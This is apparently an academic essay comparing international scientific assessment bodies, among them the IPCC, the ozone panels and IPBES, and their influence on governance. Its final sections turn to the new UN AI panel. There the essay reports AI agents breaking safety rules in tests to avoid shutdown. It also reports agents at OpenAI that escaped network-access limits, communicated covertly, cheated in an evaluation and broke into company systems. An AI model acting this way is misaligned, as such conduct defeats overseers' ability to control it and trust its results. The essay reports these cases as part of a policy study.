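Scientists acted first on the carbon budget, the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a chosen limit. *Changing climate change* (Lahn, 2020) traces the idea through IPCC drafts, review comments and interviews with scientists. The budget does not appear in AR4, published in 2007, but is one of the central ideas in AR5, published in 2013 and 2014.

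AR4 described the task as stabilising the concentration of greenhouse gases in the air. Scientists would estimate how strongly the climate responds to a given concentration, governments would choose a level, and economists would look for the cheapest way to reach it. On that description, people could keep emitting a limited amount indefinitely.

The carbon budget depends on two effects that happen to roughly cancel out. As carbon dioxide builds up, each extra tonne in the air traps a little less heat than the one before. But the oceans also absorb a smaller share of each tonne emitted, so more of it stays in the air. As a result, warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide that people have emitted.

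AR6's best estimate is that every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted causes 0.45 degrees of warming. If governments were willing to accept another 0.2 degrees from carbon dioxide, people could emit about 440 billion tonnes more. The timing of those emissions would make little difference to the warming, but after that net emissions would have to be zero. Because the remaining amount is limited, governments face the question of who may emit it. They also have to consider leaving fossil fuels in the ground, because the known supply contains many times more carbon than a limit of 1.5 or 2 degrees allows.

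When governments and scientists planned AR5 in 2009, several governments wanted to know what a 2-degree limit would require, but Lahn found no sign of interest in a carbon budget. Several research teams had just calculated one, including groups led by Myles Allen in Oxford and Malte Meinshausen in Potsdam. Some of these scientists openly wanted to change how governments set targets. Negotiators who heard their results that year replied that the findings would first have to "go through the IPCC process". Allen and Meinshausen then contributed to the AR5 chapter on long-term climate change, whose authors were looking for something new to offer policymakers.

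When delegates met in September 2013 to approve the summary, China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage on total emissions, and critics complained that one of the graphs ignored every gas except carbon dioxide. Whenever delegates asked for more information, scientists elsewhere compiled new figures for the authors in the meeting. The talks ran into the early hours of the last day, when the objectors gave in after winning some additions to the text.

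A year later, delegates accepted a table that put the budgets next to the amount of carbon in the remaining fossil fuels. This surprised the scientists, who speculated that Saudi Arabia and others had not been paying attention. Governments had also influenced the table. Some developing countries wanted a budget for 1.5 degrees, a limit researchers had barely studied. The authors produced one from models designed for higher limits, because they feared these countries would otherwise oppose the whole table.

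This is the strongest evidence so far that the panel can change what governments think they are managing. Scientists introduced the category, which was new to the panel's reports, and powerful governments failed to keep it out. That is hard to explain if governments control everything that matters. The negotiators' reply also suggests that they gave two papers in *Nature* less weight than an IPCC report.

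But the idea also reached politics by routes other than the panel. In a separate review that begins in the 1980s, Lahn (2020) attributes changes in how carbon budgets were used partly to climate science and partly to international policy. A German government advisory council had already discussed how to divide a global budget among countries. In 2012, a year before governments approved the AR5 summary, the American campaigner Bill McKibben published the essay that made the budget popular with activists. The panel's approval probably mattered more to diplomats than to campaigners.

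Some scientists disliked the idea of a carbon budget. Ken Caldeira had helped show that emissions must fall almost to zero for warming to stop, but he rejected the word "budget". He thought that if scientists called some emissions allowable, politicians would use them up and leave their successors to deal with the consequences.

### Carbon removal in the scenarios

With large-scale carbon removal, the world could exceed its carbon budget now and remove the excess carbon dioxide later. For this removal, the models rely mainly on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS). Farmers grow crops that absorb carbon dioxide, power stations burn the crops, and engineers capture the gas and bury it.

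Beck and Mahony (2018), in *The politics of anticipation*, describe how BECCS became part of the scenarios the IPCC uses. In 2006 the panel decided to leave scenario-writing to outside modellers, so that it would assess knowledge without producing it. At a meeting the next year, experts had to choose the lowest of the new pathways from two candidates, which led to 2.9 and 2.6 watts of extra heating per square metre of the earth's surface in 2100. Only one team had modelled the lower pathway, and even its creators doubted it was feasible.

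Meinshausen and others argued that leaving out the lower pathway would be prescriptive, because governments would never see that future assessed. The EU was also interested in very low emissions. A special committee checked the calculations, and an EU-funded project invited two European teams to reproduce the result. Both succeeded, as did two other teams, but every version depended on bioenergy with carbon capture and storage (BECCS) at a scale that nobody had tried. To pass, the pathway had to be logically sound and reproducible, but nobody had to show that countries would give up the land for the crops or that voters would accept the cost.

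According to Beck and Mahony, the pathway made the 2-degree goal look attainable before the Paris summit and turned a speculative technology into a serious policy option. They argue that an authoritative body can help bring about a future by describing it. They also point out that the pathway benefits today's large emitters, who can cut less now while later generations have to remove the carbon.

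Their account explains well how the pathway entered the scenarios but is less convincing about the pathway's effect on governments. They do not identify a government that would have taken a different position at Paris without the pathway. Governments at Paris also added the 1.5-degree ambition when hardly any studies had examined how to achieve it, so they evidently did not need a feasible pathway before adopting a goal. Politics may have influenced the models more than the reverse. Once governments wanted to stay below 2 degrees and emissions kept rising, modellers had few ways to meet that limit without removing carbon later.

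### In court

A judge can turn an estimate into an order that a government must obey. The clearest example began with a small box in AR4, which estimated that developed countries as a group would have to bring their emissions 25 to 40 per cent below the 1990 level by 2020 to keep warming below 2 degrees.

Negotiators discussed these figures at the Bali summit of 2007, and the box became known as the "Bali Box". An IPCC paper (2018) on how the convention uses the panel's work lists the range among the negotiators' reference points. Lahn and Sundqvist, who observed the talks from 2007 to 2009, found that people with different interests accepted the figures at first. Then the scientists behind the box calculated what developing countries would have to do. Critics called the result unfair, and the box lost much of its authority in the negotiations.

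Urgenda, an environmental foundation, sued the Dutch state for doing too little about climate change. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the state to cut emissions by at least 25 per cent from their 1990 level by the end of 2020. The 25 per cent figure was the bottom of the AR4 range. The appeal court upheld the order in 2018, and the Supreme Court did so in December 2019.

The government objected that the range applied to developed countries as a group and did not specify a Dutch share. The judges replied that a rich country that wanted to do less than the group had to justify it, and that the government had not. The Supreme Court also relied on governments' repeated endorsements of the range at climate summits, so politicians helped give the range legal force by using it.

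The government also argued that AR5 contained scenarios with smaller cuts before 2020. The appeal court replied that those scenarios assumed large-scale carbon removal later. Whether or not the IPCC's scenarios had made carbon removal politically respectable, the court considered the technology too uncertain to rely on, so it preferred the panel's older figures to its newer ones.

Dutch emissions in 2020 were about 25 per cent below the 1990 level, though the pandemic and a mild winter helped. Without the AR4 range, the judges might still have found the policy too weak, but they would have had trouble deciding how large a cut to order.

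In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland in a case brought by an association of older women. Relying on IPCC findings that the Swiss government had not disputed, the judges found that the country had violated the right to respect for private and family life. One failing was that it had not limited its national emissions through a carbon budget or a comparable measure. The government had argued that there was no established method for calculating one country's budget. Some delegations had tried to keep the idea of a carbon budget out of an IPCC summary in 2013, but by 2024 the judges expected a government to have one or something comparable.

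However, the judges set no figure and let Switzerland choose its own measures. In June 2024 the Swiss parliament declared that the country was already doing enough to comply. A court's endorsement of a number therefore does not guarantee that policy will change.

The UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice for an advisory opinion on states' climate obligations, which the court gave in July 2025. The judges had met IPCC scientists before the hearings, and they treated the panel's reports as the best available science on the causes and consequences of climate change. They regarded 1.5 degrees as the main temperature goal because governments had agreed to it in decisions after Paris. The opinion is not binding, but national courts can draw on it.

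These cases support a modest version of sense (b). All three courts treated the panel's findings as settled, and governments argued mainly about what followed from them. Governments could hardly dispute the findings, since their own delegates had approved the summaries. But the judges' authority came from national law, the European Convention on Human Rights and the UN Charter. The IPCC did not create that authority or decide how the judges used it.

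### Rising emissions

In its 2022 report on mitigation, the IPCC estimated that the world emitted 54 per cent more greenhouse gas in 2019 than in 1990, the year of its first report. This growth makes any strong form of sense (c) hard to defend, because emissions would have been very different if governments had based their decisions mainly on the reports. The panel may still have had some effect, since emissions might have grown even faster without it.

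Rolf Lidskog and Göran Sundqvist, writing in De Pryck and Hulme's book, criticise accounts of the panel's success that match each report with a political milestone, such as the first with the climate convention, the second with Kyoto and the fifth with Paris. The EU had adopted the 2-degree target 11 years before the fourth report appeared, yet these accounts usually say that the report led to the target.

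Some of the scientists who write the reports are discouraged. For *A Model at its Limits*, Bremer and Wagner (2025) interviewed nine IPCC authors between October 2024 and January 2025. They report that authors initially believed strong enough evidence would almost inevitably lead to action. After decades without that action, some doubted whether the enormous amount of unpaid work was worthwhile. Some thought the physical science group had completed its mission, though others pointed out that its findings were still becoming more precise.

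The sample was only nine people, most of them senior scientists based in Europe. Their frustration is still informative, because authors have strong motives to believe that their work matters. They did see some effects, and those with long experience of the panel regarded 2015 to 2018, when the carbon budget and the temperature limits were linked, as a turning point that made the public debate more urgent.

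In 2022 Bruce Glavovic and two colleagues declared the "social contract" between climate science and society broken, because scientists kept supplying knowledge and governments kept failing to act on it. Bremer and Wagner think the contract is being renegotiated. Part of the renegotiation is over the rule against prescribing policy. The interviewees generally thought the rule made the panel more legitimate, but at times they felt the findings clearly showed what governments should do and the rule stopped them from saying so.

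Lidskog and Sundqvist also want the panel to give more advice, particularly now that each country sets its own targets under the Paris Agreement. Better advice might help a government that wants to cut emissions but does not know how. It would do less to persuade governments that do not want to, and their delegates would have to approve it line by line. Some governments refused to "welcome" a report on a goal they had adopted themselves, so they would probably not approve instructions on how to reach it.

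## Whether other standing bodies show the same effect

The evidence so far covers only the IPCC and climate change. Emissions have risen since the panel's first report, but the climate record alone cannot show whether the panel's design is to blame or whether coal, oil and gas are hard to give up. Standing bodies on other subjects allow a comparison if one asks the same questions about each: who appoints the experts, who approves their text, which decision-maker receives it, and what changed afterwards.

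### Ozone

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once common in spray cans and refrigerators, destroy the ozone high in the atmosphere that absorbs ultraviolet light. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs. They expected to revise the limits and wrote assessment into the treaty. *Article 6*, published by the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, requires members to review the controls at least every four years. Before each review, members convene panels of experts and decide who sits on them. The panels then have a year to report. There are now three panels, covering the ozone layer, the effects of losing it, and technology and economics.

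A second clause, in the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, lets members use these assessments as the basis for tightening the limits on any substance the treaty already covers. They must try to reach consensus, but as a last resort a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, without new ratification. A government can therefore be bound by a cut it voted against, which could not happen under the climate convention.

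In London in June 1990, members replaced the 50 per cent cut with a complete phase-out of CFCs by 2000. The text cites the assessments as its basis and took effect the following March (Marine Mammal Commission, *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer*, 1990). Members were still using the procedure in Quito in 2018, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). Adding a new group of chemicals is slower because it takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members adopted the *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (published by the UK Government in 2024) in October 2016, and it came into force in January 2019. Pakistan and Malta ratified it only in late 2025, according to the Dutch Government's treaty record, *Amendment to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*.

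The technology panel differs most from the IPCC. According to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel Primer*, governments nominate and appoint its 18 to 22 members. However, nobody who currently represents a government under the treaty may sit on the panel, and members may not take instructions from governments or companies. Committees of about 20 experts cover particular uses, such as foams or refrigeration. The experts agree on the reports among themselves and record minority views, and governments do not approve the text before receiving it. The *Introduction to the special issue on ozone layer protection and climate change* (2023), a sympathetic account, describes the advice as "unedited and uncensored for political convenience". Governments bargained afterwards. In the first round, according to the UNEP Ozone Secretariat, a working group of members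 was to combine the panels' reports and draft recommendations on the controls.

Edward Parson, who studies environmental policy, explains the panel's success in *The Technology Assessment Approach to Climate Change*, a 2002 article in Issues in Science and Technology. The people who know most about replacing a chemical usually work for the companies that use it, which have no interest in helping a regulator restrict them. In 1979 the Rand Corporation and the US National Academy of Sciences both studied how far the United States could cut its use of CFCs at any price. Rand put the maximum at 25 per cent, based on industry surveys and interviews, and the Academy put it at 50. Yet within 15 years of the protocol, countries had cut ozone-depleting chemicals by 95 per cent.

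When the technology panel started work in late 1988, governments had already agreed to the 50 per cent cut and were under pressure to go further. Companies that depended on CFCs needed substitutes. Their engineers could use the panel's working groups to solve problems with competitors' engineers, protected from antitrust law, and to learn where the market was heading. The panel frequently reported that cuts could go further and faster than people had believed, and it usually turned out to be right or slightly too cautious. Its members then persuaded their own industries to switch. Unlike an assessment of the atmosphere, an assessment of technology can therefore change what it assesses.

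Parson also explains why companies did not capture the process. The organisers brought together people who understood the same technology but had different commercial interests. Firms with substitutes to sell wanted a quick phase-out, while firms that would have to buy them wanted more time, so each had a reason to check the other's claims. At first the organisers excluded the CFC producers, because negotiators distrusted them after years of obstruction.

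In *Ozone and climate governance* (2018), the sociologist Reiner Grundmann doubts that scientific assessment deserves much of the credit for the Montreal Protocol. He argues that ozone was a "tame" problem, one with a recognisable solution. Five companies in four countries dominated CFC production, and cheap substitutes were becoming available. The United States had restricted CFCs in spray cans in 1977, and its industry wanted European competitors to face similar rules. The report that established a worldwide decline in ozone came out in 1988, a year after governments signed the protocol, and the scientists who wrote it still disagreed about the causes.

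He is right about 1987, since the treaty's panels did not yet exist, but his argument is weaker for later years. Although the substitutes look cheap in hindsight, the experts of 1979 had thought deep cuts impossible, and an IPCC report, reproduced in GRID-Arendal's *Methodological and Technological issues in Technology Transfer*, describes a phase-out that was faster and cheaper than people expected in 1987. The panel probably made the phase-out easier, but it is hard to say how much, because the ban gave chemical companies a reason to invent substitutes with or without a panel. Richard Benedick, who led the American negotiators and has his own record to defend, complained that "revisionists" irritated by the stalled climate talks had started to call ozone an easy victory (Benedick 1999, in *Contrasting approaches*). Parson accepts that climate is a far larger problem but thinks governments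 could divide it by industry into smaller problems and give each to a panel of this type.

The ozone record is better evidence than the climate record for sense (c), a change in what governments decide. It is weaker evidence for sense (b), because the treaty's members gave themselves the power to bind each other before the panels met. They may have accepted majority votes only because the votes had to be based on expert assessments. If so, the prospect of a standing body helped to create a new authority. The treaty's text is consistent with that explanation but does not show why governments agreed.

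Members have now phased out nearly 99 per cent of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). But they exempted chemicals that factories use as raw material, assuming that only 0.5 per cent would escape and that use would decline. A study published in April 2026 found that this use rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 per cent escapes, which could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. The exemption is part of the treaty's definition of production, so ending it would probably take an amendment, not just a vote.

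### Sulphur in Europe

Sulphur dioxide from power stations acidifies lakes and forests, often in another country. In 1985, under a European convention on air pollution, governments agreed a protocol that required each member to cut its sulphur emissions by 30 per cent, regardless of where the sulphur fell or what the cut cost. For the next protocol, signed in Oslo in 1994, they wanted to make cuts where they would do the most good. They worked from a computer model called RAINS, built at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis near Vienna.

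The method starts from the critical load, which is the most pollution an ecosystem can absorb without significant harm, as far as scientists know. Scientists in each country mapped the critical loads of its soils and lakes, and a joint monitoring programme calculated where each country's sulphur fell. For example, if a Norwegian forest can absorb 4 kilograms of sulphur per hectare each year and receives 14, the gap is 10 kilograms. Closing every gap in Europe was too expensive, so negotiators started from a 60 per cent reduction in each gap, which would leave this forest receiving 8 kilograms. The modellers then looked for the cheapest combination of national cuts that would achieve this. A country would have to make larger cuts if it was upwind of sensitive soils and could reduce its sulphur cheaply, and smaller ones if most of its sulphur fell in the sea.

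The protocol sets a different percentage for each country. It also commits governments to keep sulphur below critical loads in the long term, as far as they can without excessive cost. But governments did not adopt the model's results unchanged. Britain promised to bring its emissions 50 per cent below 1980 levels by 2000, and 80 per cent below only by 2010.

This was a network of working groups and national institutes under the convention, not a panel like the IPCC. Nobody approved a summary line by line, and the numbers went straight to the negotiators. The case is strong evidence for sense (a) in one respect, because a unit that scientists devised became part of a legal obligation. But governments had already decided in a 1988 protocol on nitrogen oxides that future cuts should be based on critical loads, so they had chosen the category before they had the model's results for sulphur.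 It is also hard to know how much the protocol reduced emissions, because sulphur emissions would have fallen a long way without it as British power companies replaced coal with gas and heavy industry in eastern Europe collapsed.

### Radiation

The UN General Assembly created the Scientific Committee on the Effects of Atomic Radiation in 1955, long before the IPCC, when many people feared fallout from nuclear weapons tests. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation*, a United Nations University brief (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs et al., 2025), treats it as the model for later bodies. Its 31 member states nominate the scientists, and the committee reports directly to the General Assembly. The UN's regular budget pays for it, so it depends less on any single donor than the IPCC does. It estimates doses and risks, and leaves safety standards to others, such as the International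 Atomic Energy Agency.

The brief credits the committee with "fundamentally shaping" those standards but does not trace any particular limit to the committee's reports. An international group of doctors and physicists had been recommending protection against radiation since 1928, so the committee did not make radiation governable. It probably adds a common set of estimates, so that each national regulator doesn't have to review the research alone.

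Governments have seldom fought over the work of UNSCEAR, the UN's scientific committee on radiation, probably in part because no treaty negotiation depends on its next report, whereas climate talks draw on the IPCC's. Its mandate also keeps it out of the main public argument, since it can estimate how much harm a dose of radiation does but cannot weigh that harm against the benefits of nuclear power.

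Velasco and colleagues conclude that keeping assessment separate from regulation protects the experts' credibility. The ozone panels complicate this conclusion because their members, who do not make the rules themselves, work for the governments that do. They answer those governments' questions and report every year if asked, as the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/13* shows for the technology panel. According to Parson, governments rarely disputed that panel's conclusions. Credibility may depend less on the experts' distance from the regulator than on whether the regulator can edit their report.

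### Biodiversity

Governments founded IPBES, the biodiversity platform, in 2012 and modeled much of it on the IPCC. They approve its summaries line by line and elect the 25 experts who oversee its scientific work. Most members also belong to the 1992 biodiversity convention, whose negotiators use the reports. The main difference from the IPCC is that its authors are supposed to draw on Indigenous and local knowledge as well as peer-reviewed research.

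That rule led to a dispute about whose knowledge counts. Many ecologists and economists described nature's value in terms of "ecosystem services", the benefits people get from it, such as pollination and flood protection. Economists can put a price on many of these. Bolivia and others objected that the term treats nature as a stock of goods, and they wanted the platform to recognise other relationships with the land, including respect for "Mother Earth". The framework that members adopted in 2013 included both vocabularies. Leading scientists on the platform later proposed a broader term, "nature's contributions to people", to cover benefits that mean different things in different cultures. Supporters of ecosystem services replied that their concept already included culture and that a new term would confuse officials who had only just learned the old one.

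In December 2022 the convention's members agreed a new set of global targets, the Kunming-Montreal framework. One target is to restore and maintain "nature's contributions to people, including ecosystem functions and services". This fits sense (a), because people on the platform developed the term "nature's contributions to people" and governments later adopted it. But the target also keeps the older term, ecosystem services, and a government can adopt new vocabulary without changing what it protects.

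Sense (b) also has some support. Holders of Indigenous knowledge gained a recognised role in global assessments, which they had not had in the IPCC. Velasco and colleagues point out that reconciling different kinds of knowledge makes the assessments more complex and consensus harder to reach. The change was not entirely new, since governments had already agreed in the 1992 convention to respect traditional knowledge. Governments also still decide the wording of the summaries.

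### The panels on chemicals and drug resistance

Governments created a panel on chemicals, waste and pollution in 2025. That December they were still negotiating another on antimicrobial resistance, the ability of microbes to survive the drugs meant to kill them. Neither panel has had time to show an effect, but their designers have had to decide what to copy from the IPCC.

Hughes, Beynon and McDonnell (2025), in *Understanding Lessons from the IPCC to Inform the AMR Panel*, base their advice on Hughes's long study of the climate panel and on discussions with 14 people who had worked in or studied it. Their main recommendation is that the people who must act on a report should help produce it. An official who collects several ministries' comments on a draft learns the subject and starts to form a national position before any negotiation begins. The AMR panel's designers therefore have to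 decide first who will act on its reports. If hospitals and farms matter as much as ministries, a panel of governments may be the wrong form. The parent organisation also matters because it tends to determine which ministry handles the work.

They also warn that paying for travel does not make participation equal. During AR5, some authors from developing countries depended on colleagues for journal articles because the mitigation group could not give everyone free access. When AR6 authors had to meet online during the pandemic, poor internet connections cut some off. Others dropped out as the workload grew, though their names stayed on the chapters.

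Hughes and colleagues leave open whether governments need to approve the new panel's reports line by line. Some participants thought that governments would feel committed enough if they agreed the outline and reviewed the drafts, while the authors decided the final text. The ozone case supports this view, since governments there acted on reports they had not approved. But those governments had a treaty with limits they could adjust. Antimicrobial resistance has no such treaty, so the approval session may be the only time a government commits itself to the findings.

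### Which features go with influence

| Body | Who appoints the experts | Who approves the text | Who receives it | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Elected scientists choose authors, mostly from governments' nominees | Governments approve the summary line by line | Member governments and the climate convention | Its units and carbon budget entered agreements and court rulings; emissions kept rising |
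| Ozone technology panel | Governments appoint the panel, whose committee chairs choose the other experts | The experts | Members of the protocol, who can bind each other by vote | Members replaced a 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a phase-out |
| European sulphur modelling | National institutes and working groups under the convention | No line-by-line approval | Negotiators of the 1994 protocol | Each country got its own target, and critical loads became part of the treaty |
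| UN radiation committee | 31 member states | The committee | UN General Assembly | Agencies used its estimates in safety standards |
| IPBES | An expert panel elected by governments chooses authors from nominees | Governments approve the summary line by line | Member governments and the biodiversity convention | A new term entered the 2022 targets |

Line-by-line approval by governments is not associated with greater influence over decisions. Governments approve climate and biodiversity texts this way, but the clearest changes in national obligations came in ozone and sulphur, where governments did not approve the texts line by line. In those two cases, the experts had a question narrow enough to answer with a number or a named substitute, and a group of governments needed the answer for a specific decision they were about to make. Governments that will vote on a rule later can let a report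 pass without a fight because they can still object at the vote. In climate talks no such vote follows, which may be why delegates fight over the report itself.

All five bodies have lasted, so permanence does not distinguish the strong cases from the weak ones. The number of experts does not either. Velasco and colleagues report that the United States, Canada and Australia rejected a global assessment of agricultural science that criticised industrial farming, although more than 400 people had worked on it between 2005 and 2008. A standing body might have done better than this one-off exercise, but the three countries are also large exporters of industrially farmed crops and might have rejected the same findings from anyone.

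A more serious weakness of the comparison is that governments choose the design to suit the problem. They may have accepted binding votes on ozone because they expected the cuts to be affordable. If so, governments adopted the procedure, and it succeeded, because the problem was easy, and the same procedure would achieve little for climate even if governments agreed to it. Scholars also tend to study bodies that survived. With only five cases, which differ in funding, mandate, membership, procedures and subject, almost any feature can be made to look decisive.

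Comparisons within a single body avoid some of this, because its rules stay the same. Parson reports that the ozone technology panel did not always succeed. When companies believed they could block further controls, they did not take part seriously, and the reports were technically weak and easier to challenge. When a judgement was likely to make or ruin particular firms, their experts withheld information. Parson relies on his own assessment of which reports were weak, and companies may have resisted most where substitutes were hardest to find. Still, the appointments, approval rules and treaty were the same whether the panel succeeded or failed, while companies' expectations that governments would regulate them anyway differed. The panel's influence therefore seems to have depended on governments whose authority companies already took seriously.

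## The scientific panels on AI and what they have done so far

Two international scientific bodies on artificial intelligence are already at work, but no global treaty limits what the most powerful systems may do or who may build them. By contrast, governments signed the Montreal Protocol before its expert panels first met. If assessment bodies help create political authority, the effect should be easier to see in AI, where hardly any international authority exists yet.

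### From the first proposal to the Bletchley summit

Canada and France proposed an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, modeled on the IPCC, in December 2018. The United States did not join at first because its officials feared the panel would duplicate work at the OECD and slow AI development. In June 2020 the two governments and their partners launched a looser body, the Global Partnership on AI, and the United States joined. Its experts ran projects on subjects such as data and the future of work, but they had no mandate to review the research regularly and tell governments what was known. The partnership merged with the OECD's AI work in 2024.

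The idea came back in 2023, after ChatGPT made AI a subject for heads of government. That October, two weeks before a British summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman and Schmidt, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman had co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Eric Schmidt had run Google. Their panel would regularly tell governments which AI models existed, what they could do, what risks they carried and where they might be in three years. It would gather existing knowledge and propose no policies. It would also give companies a trusted body to report to before any law required them to.

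Suleyman and Schmidt wrote that the panel would work like the IPCC, with computer scientists in charge "rather than political appointees or diplomats". Their description leaves out the governments, which make up half of the IPCC's design. They also expected the panel both to inform and to shape the norms for reporting on AI around the world.

They argued mainly that politicians did not understand AI well enough to regulate it. Both men had business interests in the industry, and requiring a review before regulation can delay regulation. Some American agencies supported the IPCC in 1987 in the hope of such a delay. The argument still has some merit, because the UN's panel has since found that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

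### Two bodies, one scientist

Governments at the Bletchley summit commissioned a report on the state of the science, which became the International AI Safety Report. The UN General Assembly created its own panel two years later. People easily confuse the two because the Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and co-chairs the UN panel.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN AI Panel |
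|---|---|---|
| Who set it up | Governments at the Bletchley summit, November 2023 | UN General Assembly, August 2025 |
| Subject | Capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, and ways to reduce the risks | Opportunities, risks and impacts of all non-military AI |
| Who writes | About 100 experts under Bengio | 40 members whom the Assembly appointed |
| Governments' part in the text | Their nominees comment on drafts | None |
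| Published by December 2026 | Interim report (May 2024), full reports (January 2025 and February 2026), two shorter updates (late 2025) | Preliminary report (July 2026), thematic briefs (September and November 2026) |

The International AI Safety Report is only partly a standing body. Its editions have appeared ahead of summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi, and it has relied on British support. Britain's AI Safety Institute housed the secretariat for the interim edition, the UK government's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024). No founding resolution would oblige anyone to continue the report if the hosts of future summits lost interest. About 30 governments, the European Union, the UN and the OECD name experts to comment, but the writers decide what goes in. Companies such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have also reviewed drafts, though the ozone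 panels gave industry a larger role.

The UN AI Panel has a firmer legal basis. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments promised to create it, and the General Assembly established it in resolution 79/325 on 26 August 2025, according to the United Nations. More than 2,600 people were candidates for its 40 seats, which have three-year terms. In February 2026 the Assembly appointed the members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay opposed. The members come from 37 countries, and only China, Germany and the United States have two.

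After those appointments, governments have no formal control over the text. Members serve in a personal capacity, and nobody at the UN reviews or approves their findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). UN officials run the secretariat but do not direct the scientific work. In this respect the panel is closer to the ozone technology panel than to the IPCC.

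The panel worked quickly, publishing its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its members first met on 3 March. The IPCC took 21 months from its first session to its first report. But governments that did not approve the panel's text have not committed themselves to it. The report expresses the members' "broad consensus" and leaves each of them free to disagree on particular points. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) also reports links between the panel and people who financed AI companies.

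Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, thinks scientific panels lose authority when scientific credibility and political legitimacy fall out of balance. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he cites climate and biodiversity as cases where the right balance can lead governments to act together. The climate and biodiversity panels have a more mixed record than that, but his warning does apply to the UN's new AI panel, which has relatively little government involvement to give it legitimacy.

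### The American objection

The United States opposes global governance of AI in principle. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that his government totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over the technology. When the Assembly voted on the panel's members, the American delegate called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence, and said AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The administration believes that elected national governments should make the rules, and that an international bureaucracy would hold back a technology that stands to benefit people everywhere.

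This fits a wider policy. In a May 2026 Security Council debate that was not about AI, the American diplomat Michael DeSombre complained of institutions driven by a "transnationalism that seeks to dissolve individual State sovereignty", according to the United Nations' *Amid Relentless Conflict, Crisis, UN Remains Beacon of Hope*. On AI, the administration relies more on the companies. In September 2026 President Trump brought together several top executives, who signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* describes as mainly self-regulation.

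The panel's 40 scientists can only publish reports, so the objection to "centralised control" makes more sense if a shared assessment is the first step towards shared rules. The panel's sponsors give some grounds for thinking so. The resolution that created the panel also created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance for it to inform, and when the preliminary report came out, the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, said that the world "cannot govern what it cannot understand". American officials and co-productionists therefore agree that assessment and governance belong together, though they draw opposite conclusions. The vote is still poor evidence that the panel has influence, because the administration also left the IPCC and would probably have opposed a new UN body on most subjects.

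### The preliminary report

The panel finished its first publication, a preliminary report, just before the first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The report covers science, health, work, security, human rights, children and culture as well as the technology itself (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026). More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week. According to one study the panel cites, the length of some software tasks that leading systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal with little supervision. There is no scientific guarantee that they will follow their instructions, and in laboratory tests some have broken safety rules to avoid being shut down.

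The panel also describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence to decide well, but AI develops so quickly that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act. This answers the argument that politicians should understand AI before they regulate it. The panel is also warning its readers not to wait for its own findings to become certain, which is unusual for an assessment body. It does not say which rules governments should adopt in the meantime.

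The UN panel's co-chairs speak more freely when they speak for themselves. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel peace laureate, said at the launch that "the forces driving AI forward are not the forces that will deliver its benefits", according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). That is a political judgement about companies and markets, and a critic could fairly ask whether a co-chair of a non-prescriptive panel should make it. Climate scientists have faced the same question for decades.

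### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The panel may also publish short briefs between its annual reports. The first, published on 21 September 2026 as heads of government gathered in New York for the General Assembly, covered an incident at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Between May and July, AI agents that the company was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks got around the limits on their network access, communicated when they should have been working separately, and cheated in an evaluation. They broke into parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, which runs a platform developers use to share AI models, without a person directing the individual steps.

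*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, draws on the two companies' disclosures, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that tests AI systems. The panel did not conduct its own investigation. The paper gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and makes no recommendations, but it reviews methods from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity that governments might copy, such as reporting incidents and using several layers of protection.

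This was far quicker than anything the IPCC does. The panel assessed an event within about two months of its end, while world leaders were already discussing it. Working this quickly meant less checking, and the panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version" that it expects to revise.

### What governments are asked to control

Sense (a) concerns what becomes an object of governance. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot count on being able to steer an autonomous AI system, limit what it does or shut it down. The 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report had used the term for hypothetical futures in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. The panel's threshold is lower, since people could have lost control of a system even if they eventually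 stopped it, provided they could not do so reliably. This definition turns a possible catastrophe into something officials could in principle test for in existing systems.

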